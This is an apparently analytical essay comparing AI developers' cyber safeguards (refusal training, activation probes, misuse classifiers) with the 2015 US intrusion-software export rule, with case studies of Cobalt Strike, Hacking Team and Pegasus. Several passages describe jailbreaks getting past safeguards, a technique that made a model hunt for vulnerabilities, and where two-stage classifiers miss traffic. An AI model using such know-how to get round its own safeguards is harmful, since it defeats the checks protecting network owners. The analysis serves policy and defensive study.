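# Model safeguards as a control on cyber misuse, and the comparison with the 2015 intrusion software rule

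## The 2015 export rule and the argument that AI models are different

Model safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to try to prevent people from using its models to cause harm. They include training models to decline certain requests, filters that block requests, account monitoring, and the ability to cut off customers. These safeguards now matter a great deal in cybersecurity because the strongest models can break into computer networks without human help. Governments have to decide whether developers' own safeguards are enough, or whether such models should fall under the export rules that cover arms and some hacking software.

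The closest precedent is the US Commerce Department's 2015 proposal to require export licences for software that helps people break into computers. Security researchers objected that the rule would burden people who defend networks while barely affecting attackers, and the department never put that version into force. How well this experience applies to AI depends on how closely a model running on its developer's servers resembles a program that customers buy and run on their own computers.

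### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual use

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not want. For example, a home router's login page might set aside memory for a 64-character username but never check the username's length. If someone enters 200 characters, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the router will run. A carefully built username can change that address so that the router runs instructions contained in the username.

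That username is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Exploits have become harder to write over the years because many devices now block instructions from running in memory meant for data, and shuffle memory addresses at every start so that an attacker cannot know which address to write. A working exploit usually has to get round both defences.

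The exploit is the same whoever holds it. A criminal can use it to take over strangers' routers. The researcher who found the flaw can send it to the router's maker as proof that the problem is real, and the maker's engineers can run it after the repair to check that it now fails. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own network, can use it to find the routers that nobody has updated. Security people call such things dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack (in export law the word also has an older sense, useful for both civil and military ends). Telling the uses apart requires knowing who is running the exploit, against which machine, and with whose permission, and the code doesn't contain that information.

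### What the 2013 Wassenaar text controlled

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states, 41 of them as of 2015, to coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The members revise common control lists by consensus at a meeting each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own law, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). That document was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls on dual-use goods.

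In December 2013 the members added two families of items. The first consisted of systems that search and index the traffic of a whole national network and map a person's contacts. That entry was narrow because it covered only products that performed every function on a list. The second family, which concerned "intrusion software", caused the problems that followed.

The definition has two parts, neither of which depends on intent or permission. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which include the two memory defences described above. It must also either take or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. The router exploit meets both parts. The members excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, software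 that runs virtual computers, copy-protection software, and tracking software that owners install on their own equipment.

Having defined intrusion software, the members did not put it on the control list. They listed the things around it:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software specially designed for the same purposes, along with software for developing or producing the listed items;
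- technology required for the development of intrusion software, where "technology" has its export-law meaning of technical information.

The entries for systems and software fit a commercial spyware product fairly well. An operator uses the product's console to build a piece of spyware, send it to a target's phone and read the data it sends back. The console needs a licence but the spyware on the phone does not, so a traveller with an infected phone exports nothing on the list. The technology entry covers much more. BIS read it as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which covers a memo on how an overlong username defeats the router's shuffled addresses.

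### The proposal of May 2015 and the reaction

On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed requiring a licence to export any of these items to any country except Canada. The usual exceptions to licensing would not have applied, apart from some for exports to the US government or on its behalf. BIS also confirmed that the new entries covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software.

BIS planned to look favourably on applications to export to US companies and their subsidiaries outside the most sensitive countries, to established commercial partners in a group of friendly states, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors. It would presumptively deny applications for any product that contained or supported a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence)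 or a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw the maker has not yet had the chance to fix). Applicants would have had to describe what their product did and whose components it used, and to provide source code if BIS asked.

BIS wrote that it did not know what impact the rule would have. It invited comments until 20 July, although the law does not require this for foreign-affairs rules. It asked companies whether the rule would hurt their legitimate vulnerability research and how many extra licences they would need. It estimated that the paperwork would take 58 minutes per application, and said it expected to issue broad licences that would soften the effect.

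The rule drew about 300 comments, some from outside the security industry. The signatories of one joint filing, hosted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), include the Open Technology Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and Collin Anderson, a computer scientist who studies internet controls. Security researchers complained that the rule would cover ordinary defensive work, as it would in the router example.

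A researcher in Ohio who finds a flaw in a Taiwanese company's device may want to warn the company. A useful report explains how to use the flaw to take control of the device, because a maker told only that its login page crashes may not act for months. On BIS's reading, that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher needs a licence before sending it. Because the maker doesn't yet know of the flaw, the exploit is also a zero-day, a category for which BIS meant to deny licences by default. US export rules generally don't cover published information, so the researcher could, oddly, have posted the whole technique online, where criminals could read it, without a licence.

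Bug bounties make the licensing problem larger. A company with a bounty programme pays outsiders, wherever they live, for reports of flaws, and its engineers then discuss the details with them, often across borders. Licensing would also slow incident response, the work of containing an attack that is under way. Responders in several countries often exchange the attacker's code and their notes on how it works within hours, while a licence takes weeks.

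A company could have broken the rule without sending anything abroad. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". A security team in Seattle with an Indian and a German engineer would have needed licences before those two could read their colleagues' research. BIS had at least partly anticipated this, since it asked companies how many deemed-export licences they would need.

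Katie Moussouris set up Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties and later joined the US expert group that renegotiated the text. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the 2013 language was so broad that it "inadvertently placed vulnerability disclosure, incident response, and coordinated defense under export controls". She was a party to the dispute, but the text of the BIS proposal supports her point about breadth. It is less clear how much harm the rule would have done. The United States never enforced the 2015 version, so the damage to American defenders was only a prediction, though it came from people who did this work every day, and nobody found out how much BIS's broad licences would have helped.

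The other half of the complaint, that attackers would hardly notice, is also only partly true. Criminals do not apply for export licences, but a licensing rule can constrain companies that sell spyware to governments, because they have offices, lawyers and bank accounts. The 2015 lesson is therefore weaker where a supplier has to answer to a regulator than where the attacker operates entirely outside the law.

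### From the 2017 exemptions to License Exception ACE

In 2016 the US government took the text back to Wassenaar, and by the end of 2017 the members had agreed to narrow it. The tool entries now covered the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of the looser "operation" and "communication". The members also removed two activities from the technology controls. Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* lists these as "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Broadly, disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, and incident response means exchanging the information that responders need to deal with an attack. The change allowed a researcher in Ohio to write to people in Taiwan about a vulnerability they were responsible for fixing.

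The controls entered US law four years later, in October 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule, *Information Security Controls*. The rule imposed the controls on national security and anti-terrorism grounds and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to most destinations without a licence. The changes took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, and BIS settled the final wording of the exception that May in *Information Security Controls* (2022).

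ACE covers exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and deemed exports, according to the regulation in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*. Its limits depend on the recipient. US rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group E holds those under the tightest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, and group D holds those that raise security or weapons concerns, such as China and Russia. ACE excludes group E and, with narrow exceptions, government users in group D, according to the official text from the Bureau of Industry and Security. PocketLaw's *Section 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, a republished copy of the regulation, gives the limits on private users.

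| Recipient | Position under ACE |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country (groups E:1 and E:2) | No exception; the exporter needs a licence |
| A government body in a group D country | No exception, apart from narrow cases |
| A private user in a country of national-security concern or under a US arms embargo (groups D:1 and D:5) | No exception, unless the user is on the favoured list, the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or the transfer is a deemed export |
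| Most other recipients | Exception applies |

Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) lists subsidiaries of US companies, banks, insurers and civil health institutions among the favoured users. The narrow cases for governments concern Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are in both group D and a friendlier group. Police or courts there may, for example, receive traces of an attack on a favoured user's systems. For every entry in the table, an exporter may not use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know at the time of export, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission.

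*BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, was less positive about ACE than BIS was. It granted that ACE may cover most countries but called it "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of transactions. The two descriptions are compatible, because even when ACE covers the destination, an exporter still has to establish who the customer is, whether a government backs it, and what the customer plans to do.

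BIS's 2015 proposal controlled software based on what it does, whereas this rule depends on who will have the software and why. That change protected defenders, but it also made the control rely heavily on what the exporter knows on the day the item leaves.

### What AI models can now do

The newest measurements of AI hacking come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which people or models practise attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. The institute made Zero Energy harder and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,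 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

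The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so these figures show what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, not how hard that is. The range also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, found a similar jump on different material. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Even with a generous discount for the test conditions, governments would want to keep this ability from criminals, and defenders would want to have it.

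### Does the 2015 lesson apply to models?

Moussouris's Luta Security essay responds to the June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and treats the order as a repeat of the 2013 mistake. Defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the fix. Attackers want much the same skill, and she argues that developers cannot remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. US export controls cannot reach foreign models or open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), and she expects many of these to catch up within months. She concludes that restricting the American models harms defence and does "nothing to impede attackers".

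She knows the Wassenaar history firsthand and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She also runs a company that handles vulnerability reports, and she was arguing to end a particular order. Neither fact makes her wrong. But her essay mostly leaves aside that a hosted model, unlike an exploit kit, stays with its supplier, and the strength of the analogy depends on this difference.

The opposing argument begins there. Written out in full, as a reconstruction and not in any one advocate's words, it has six premises.

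1. **A shipped tool leaves its seller no control over use.** Once an exploit kit is on the customer's machine, the customer can aim it at anyone, copy it and pass it on, and the seller need never hear of it. Whatever a government wants to know about the customer, it has to find out before delivery.

2. **The host of a model is present at every use, and can refuse, block and watch.** A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and they never hold the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, without which nobody can run it. Every step of an attack that relies on the model therefore passes through the host's machines while it is happening.

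3. **The host can tell harmful from defensive use closely enough.** Perfection is not the standard. The host has to stop enough attackers to matter while turning away few enough defenders that they do not end up where the 2015 rule would have put them. It has some material that an export officer never had, including the wording of the request, the code that came with it, the history of the account and, in some cases, proof of who the user is.

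4. **The safeguards hold against people who are trying to defeat them.** Stopping a careless or lazy user is not enough. If skilled attackers can get round the safeguards while honest users put up with the refusals, the result is the 2015 pattern again, with a private company administering it.

5. **Equally capable models are not available without safeguards.** An attacker whom one developer turns away must not be able to get the same help from an open-weight model, or from another developer with looser rules. A delay may be worth having even if it is temporary, so this premise comes in weaker and stronger versions, depending on how long the gap lasts.

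6. **A government can verify the safeguards and rely on them.** Officials need some means of checking that the safeguards work as the developer describes, and some assurance that the developer will not weaken them next month to please customers. Without that, the safeguards may do good, but a government cannot sensibly count on them in place of a rule of its own.

On this argument, the 2015 lesson therefore does not carry over to AI models. The lesson was that a control on dual-use hacking tools burdens defenders and misses attackers, because it acts once, at the border, on a tool that works the same for everyone. A model's host can instead decide on each request. It can help the researcher in Ohio with the router, refuse to help an attacker with the same router, and reverse either decision the next day.

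The argument depends on all six premises. Good safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can download an equally capable one, and monitoring every request doesn't help a host that can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal. Moussouris's point that repairing and attacking software require the same skill challenges the third premise, and her forecast about foreign and open-weight models challenges the fifth.

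If one of the six premises failed, that would not justify the opposite policy either. Even if safeguards proved unreliable, an export rule that kept hosted models from foreign defenders could still be the worse choice, for the reasons researchers gave in 2015. The premises concern whether the old objection applies to models. Someone who rejects the argument still has to establish whether a licence requirement would work better than the safeguards.

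## What control a seller keeps over a shipped hacking tool

Premise 1 treats control as something a seller either has or lacks. In practice a supplier can keep one kind of control over a product and lose the others. Post-delivery control, a supplier's power to restrict, watch, change or withdraw a tool after the customer has it, is really four powers:

- choosing the user, which means deciding who gets the tool and keeping it from passing to anyone else;
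- restricting the task, so that the tool works only on certain targets or for certain purposes;
- seeing the use, either as it happens or from records afterwards;
- changing or withdrawing the tool, for example by altering how it works or switching it off.

Choosing the user belongs on the list because it still matters after the sale. Careful vetting achieves little if the customer can hand the tool to someone else the next day.

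Suppose a seller packages the router exploit with a scanner that finds vulnerable routers, and sells the package as a file. The buyer can pass on copies, and the seller receives no information about their use. The seller could add a password or a list of forbidden targets, but those checks would run on the user's own computer, where the user can delete them. Releasing a better version won't stop the old one from working. The exploit stops working on a router only when the router's maker fixes the flaw and its owner installs the fix. The seller of a copied exploit kit has none of the four powers, so premise 1 holds for that case, though it fits other hacking tools less well.

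### Metasploit and Stuxnet

Metasploit is a free framework for testing networks. The security researcher H. D. Moore released it in 2003, and Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. It collects exploits for known vulnerabilities and programs to run on a machine after breaking in. Anyone can download, change and share the source code. The maintainers can drop an exploit from the next release, but everyone who has the previous release keeps the exploit. They gave up control on purpose, so that administrators could test their own machines with the methods that criminals already had.

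Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was not sold to customers. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, used it themselves. But they had much the same problem as a seller, because the plant's control systems had no internet connection and the makers could not count on steering the worm once it was inside. They wrote the restrictions into the code instead.

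The worm spread between Windows computers and searched each one for the Siemens software that programs industrial controllers. Where it found that software, it checked the controller's model and the attached equipment. It searched for frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, from one Finnish and one Iranian maker, running at the high frequencies that centrifuges need. It altered the speeds only if everything matched. An infected USB stick could infect at most three computers, and the worm stopped spreading after 24 June 2012.

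These checks limited Stuxnet's damage much better than its spread. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, some 40% of them outside Iran, yet no one has confirmed physical damage at any plant other than the target. Copies with internet access also contacted their makers' servers and could download new code, until defenders took over the servers' addresses. But these restrictions applied only to unmodified copies. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, ordinary criminals had put one of its Windows exploits into their own malware, without the target checks.

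### Cobalt Strike

Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. A small program called Beacon runs on the compromised machine and receives commands from the tester's "team server". Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, writes that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". Fortra therefore screens every order and trial request for warning signs, checks foreign buyers against US sanctions lists, and asks whether each buyer has a plausible use for the product. Some customers must also sign a statement of how they will use it. Fortra deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading defences.

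Fortra has less control after the sale. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, the team server checks for a valid licence file at startup and at 10 o'clock every morning. A running server shuts down 14 days after the licence expires. Cobalt Strike also writes a four-byte customer number into the attack files it generates, so an investigator who captures one can link it to a licence. The software contacts Fortra only for updates, so the company cannot see whom a customer is attacking. Because the licence check reads a date from a file on the customer's machine, Fortra can let a licence lapse but has no obvious way to end it early.

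All of this assumes the licence check is still there. Criminals have stolen older versions and "cracked" them, altering the program so that it runs without a licence. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies. On a separate page, Microsoft estimates that hackers used them to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years.

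Fortra could not switch those copies off, so it targeted the servers that controlled them. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which helps health organisations share information about attacks, to disrupt them. The three could then ask internet providers and national response teams to take the servers offline. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a week of police action against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 were offline.

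Two years after the court order, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80%. The average time from detection to takedown was under one week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. These figures come from the tool's owner, count only copies that somebody noticed, and don't measure how many criminals switched to another tool. Even so, a fall of that size is hard to dismiss, and it's a better result than premise 1 suggests. But the control came from courts, police and internet providers. It took years to organise, and a ransomware gang can still finish an attack in less time than a takedown takes.

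### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a spyware product called Remote Control System. An infected phone or computer sent its data through a relay that hid the destination, to a server where the customer read it. After an intruder hacked the company in July 2015, its chief executive, David Vincenzetti, told an Italian newspaper that Hacking Team installed and updated the system but "can't in any way know what it's used for".

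The company's emails contradicted much of this. VICE reported that Hacking Team had put a unique watermark in each customer's copy of the spyware and another in each customer's collector. If a sample turned up in public, staff could look up which customer it came from and shut down the anonymizer. The leaked source code also included a script that disabled a collector until somebody restarted it. Less than two weeks before the emails leaked, the company secretly scanned its customers' collectors in what its technology chief called "a little census".

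So Hacking Team could trace a sample and, at least for a time, stop a customer's operation. It seems to have built these powers mostly to protect itself. The census was meant to find customers whose settings would let outside researchers expose them, and it identified three, in Azerbaijan, Morocco and Italy. The operations chief, Daniele Milan, did suggest closing the Ethiopian intelligence agency's account over its use of RCS, but the reason he gave, quoted in OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked*, was that the agency's "reckless and clumsy usage" had damaged the company. In another email he noted that "700k is a relevant sum".

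The break-in at Hacking Team became public on 5 and 6 July, two weeks before comments closed on the Commerce Department's proposed export rule. The intruder published nearly 400 gigabytes of data, according to Citizen Lab (2015), a University of Toronto research group that had been tracing the company's customers. The data included the source code of RCS. By 8 July the company was saying that anyone could now deploy the software "against any target of their choice", as *Surveillance company loses control of flagship spy program* (2015) reported.

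The leak also contained exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in, and attackers began using them almost at once. Patricia's *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, on the blog of the security company F-Secure, lists six criminal exploit kits that added the first of these exploits. F-Secure saw Flash attacks rise between 6 and 9 July. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, and attacks began to fall about two days later. Shadowserver's *The Italian Connection* traces two of the Flash exploits to several separate espionage groups, apparently in China, which had shared tools for using them. Hacking Team's watermarks and kill script were useless against all these attackers, who did not need its servers or updates.

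Supporters of the 2015 rule could rightly point to a company that had sold spyware to repressive governments. Opponents could rightly reply that Italy was already a Wassenaar member, and that an export licence wouldn't have stopped a thief. The episode also showed that when a control depends on secrecy, one theft can end it for every copy at once.

### Pegasus and control by the vendor

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. NSO has long described itself as having little involvement in its customers' work. OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* quotes the company's statement to reporters that it "does not operate the systems that it sells".

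Sworn testimony suggests much closer involvement by NSO. It comes from a lawsuit that WhatsApp brought in California over attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. According to WhatsApp's filings, described in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. An NSO vice-president testified that NSO obtained the WhatsApp accounts that carried the attacks. NSO also set up and controlled the servers that installed Pegasus and delivered the stolen data. NSO disputed this reading and repeated that only its customers operate the system. EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the court found NSO itself liable for the intrusions. NSO has appealed. The finding didn't settle how much NSO's staff can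 see of a customer's targets.

NSO restricts targets in one crude way. It has said for years that Pegasus cannot infect phones with American numbers. But in December 2021, Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters related to the country. The block would not have caught these phones because they had foreign numbers.

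NSO can also cut customers off. It says it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023, which it estimates led to $57 million in lost revenue. In 2024, it says, it opened three investigations, dropped one customer, and made another accept human rights training and monitoring. These counts come from NSO's own reports, as described in TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, and outsiders can't check them because NSO did not name the customers. The WhatsApp case provides some support, since NSO admitted in court documents to cutting off ten customers for abuse, according to a November 2024 report included in coverage collected by the digital rights group Access Now.

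| Tool | Choosing the user | Restricting the task | Seeing the use | Changing or withdrawing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied exploit kit | No | No | No | No |
| Metasploit, free edition | No | No | No | Future releases only |
| Stuxnet | No; it spread by itself | Yes, by checks in the code | Partly, from copies with internet access | Partly, by online updates and a fixed end date |
| Cobalt Strike, licensed | Yes, by vetting | By contract only | No, but captured files carry a customer number | By letting the licence lapse |
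| Cobalt Strike, cracked | No | No | No | No, but outsiders can take down servers |
| RCS before the leak | Yes | By contract only | Partly, by watermarks and scans | Yes, by disabling servers |
| RCS after the leak | No | No | No | No |
| Pegasus | Yes | By phone number | Disputed | Yes |

Some makers of hacking tools therefore did offer control after delivery. Several could choose their customers, Stuxnet's makers and NSO limited targets, and both spyware companies could stop a customer's operations. Premise 1 does hold in a narrower form. A supplier loses control of any copy that can run without the supplier's servers, unless the supplier wrote the restriction into the code and nobody has removed it. Tools therefore fall on a range from the shipped file to the hosted service, with Pegasus far from the exploit kit.

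None of these products had a system that judged the content of each request. Pegasus's block on American numbers comes closest because it applies to every attempt, but a country code doesn't show whether the target is a kidnapper or a newspaper editor. A system that judged requests would also have had very little to examine, because a Pegasus customer enters a phone number and gives no reason. A person asking an AI model for help with an attack usually has to describe the target, supply code and report what happened at each step, so a misuse classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests and answers) has more information to judge.

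### Is spyware run as a service like a hosted model?

If WhatsApp's account of Pegasus is right, NSO is in a similar technical position to the host of an AI model. The customer sends a request, the supplier's machines do much of the work, and the supplier could refuse. On the four powers, Pegasus is closer to a hosted model than to an exploit kit. The record of spyware companies therefore counts against the argument that hosting solves the 2015 problem, because these companies had a good deal of control and abuse continued anyway.

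Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus Project*, an investigation by a consortium of journalists with Amnesty International, worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The journalists concluded that NSO's customers had selected these numbers for surveillance, and they identified at least 180 journalists among the owners. A number's presence on the list doesn't show that the phone was infected, and NSO has denied that the list was its own. Separate evidence came in July 2026, when Citizen Lab reported that someone had repeatedly used Pegasus to hack the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament. According to The Hacker News, he was serving on the parliament's inquiry into spyware abuse at the time.

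NSO's lawyer Chaim Gelfand told that inquiry in June 2022 that NSO assessed the rule of law in each customer's country before selling, but that "working on publicly available information is never going to be enough". Security Affairs, which reported the testimony, adds that NSO cancelled several contracts after the abuses had made headlines. Journalists and researchers found the abuse first, often by examining victims' phones, and NSO, which had access to the system, acted later.

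One reason is that the customers are intelligence agencies and police forces, which don't want a foreign company looking at their targets. NSO, which then had 60 customers in 40 countries, told The Jerusalem Post that confidentiality prevents it from informing victims even when it has established misuse. NSO also claimed to have ruled out particular targets in less than a day. The Indian news site The Wire asked how it could have done so, since a proper check would seem to require going through the customers' own logs.

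The other reason is the money a seller loses by dropping a customer. Dropping six customers in 2022 and 2023 cost NSO an average of $9.5 million per customer, a large loss for a company with a few dozen customers. A large AI developer has millions of users, most of whom have no interest in hacking, and closing one account costs it almost nothing. Its terms also usually allow it to inspect suspicious requests. Both differences give a developer a better chance of policing its customers than NSO had, but they shrink when the customer is a government agency or a very large company that pays for privacy and could take its business elsewhere.

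The suppliers also sell different things. Pegasus is made to break into phones, so its seller couldn't refuse harmful requests in general without closing the business. An AI developer can refuse to help with an attack and still sell the same customer help with a spreadsheet. The spyware record therefore doesn't show that AI developers will police their customers badly, only that a government can infer very little about how often a supplier will refuse requests from the fact that it can.

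Outsiders have trouble checking what a spyware seller does, even with a court's help. After WhatsApp won an injunction against NSO in 2025, it alleged that NSO had kept targeting its users, citing 23 new accounts that showed signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not fully explain how it had found them, because that would teach spyware companies how to hide. In October 2026, the judge ruled that the evidence was insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

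### Moving out of reach

Governments can regulate spyware companies, but the companies have often responded by moving. Wassenaar export controls bind only its members, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that no member can veto another's sale or formally review it in advance. Israel, where NSO is based, isn't a member. It has similar controls in its own law, but *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) finds Israel's rules on intrusion software less strict than the 2013 text, and notes that companies can escape licensing by moving their offices.

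The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on a study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get around country-based controls. For example, when export controls limited the Israeli company QuaDream, it reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel.

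The Atlantic Council expects the same trouble with AI, but the parallel is rather weak for vendors. A spyware company needs some engineers, a few exploits and rented servers, and can reopen in another country within months, while a leading AI developer depends on enormous data centres and many staff. Customers can move much more easily than developers. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because US export restrictions on the parents did not cover their subsidiaries' use of AI.

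## Refusal training and misuse classifiers in a hosted model

The host of an AI model receives each request in words and can act on it before the user gets anything back. Premise 2 depends on this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they act on requests at this stage, mostly in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to explain their tests and safeguards.

### The path of one request

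Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Suppose someone pastes the source code of the router's login page into it and asks for a username that would let them take over the router.

The host first checks which models the customer may use, and under what restrictions, using the login or API key (a code that identifies a customer's software) sent with the request. It may give a vetted security team a version that refuses less, or move an account that has already drawn suspicion to one that refuses more.

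The language model then converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Fable 5's first classifier is a probe, a small program that checks those activations for signs of a cyberattack. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation, and Anthropic runs it on all traffic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the probe sends anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is itself a language model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

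If the classifiers let a request through, the model may still decline it because of its training. The checks also have to cover what the model writes, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of probes that detect patterns that often precede harmful content. When the probes detect such a pattern, the system pauses the answer while another check examines it, then either resumes or blocks it.

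The user gets an answer, a block, or an answer from a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, requests that trigger Fable 5's classifiers go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user which model replied. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a block and a reason code by default, though its developer can choose to have the weaker model answer instead.

The router request is easy to classify because it asks for an exploit outright. An AI agent working on a real target runs a command, reads the result and tries something else, perhaps for hundreds of turns, and its purpose may only become clear after several of them. Anthropic checked Fable 5's safeguards against 410 attempts to build exploits for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. But the model had evidently done some work before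 each flag, and Anthropic did not try to disguise the task.

### How refusal training works

After its first round of training, a language model has learned to continue text, including text about exploits, but has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then add that tendency through refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.

In outline, the developer writes a policy and collects requests that test it. The model answers them, and people or other models score the answers against the policy. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The requests must include harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen program, and the scoring must penalise refusing them. Otherwise the model learns to refuse anything that mentions an attack.

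For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added training in simulated working environments, because an agent can do harm through the commands it runs even if everything it writes to the user is harmless. It also added adversarial training, in which attacking models write jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and GPT-6 Astra learns to resist them.

OpenAI scores the model on "safe completion", meaning that its words and actions stay within the policy. A safe completion can be a refusal or a partial answer. For the router request, the model might explain why an unchecked length is dangerous and rewrite the faulty function, but leave out the username. This gives an honest programmer most of what they need, but it also explains the flaw to an attacker, so the approach works best where a flaw is hard to exploit even once it is understood.

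Refusal training adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to refuse certain requests, but unusual wording can still change its response. Engineers can't edit this tendency directly, because the weights contain no list of forbidden requests. The tendency also varies between models from the same company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. To correct such a fault, the developer has to train the model further and then test it again, because the new training may affect other behaviour. Anyone who obtains the weights can also try to train the tendency away.

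### What a separate classifier adds

A developer can replace a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, while a US export order kept Fable 5 offline. Amazon researchers had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic trained a new classifier between 12 and 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The repair took less than three weeks, with much of the company's attention on it, while Fortra's campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike took years.

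To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic altered examples of harmful exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks that concerned it most. It then ran automated attackers against the classifiers and added the attacks they generated to the training data. It weighted the data towards long agent tasks because it believed these make widespread abuse possible.

The second classifier reads text, so it is less tied to a particular model than the first and can serve several. When Anthropic held a public contest to find jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, it protected the model with the same text classifier that Fable 5 uses. It had to train a new probe, however, because a probe reads one model's activations, which follow different patterns in every model. Both companies seem to use two stages mainly because a second language model is too expensive to run on everything. The first stage has to catch nearly all the harmful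 traffic, since the second never receives what the first misses.

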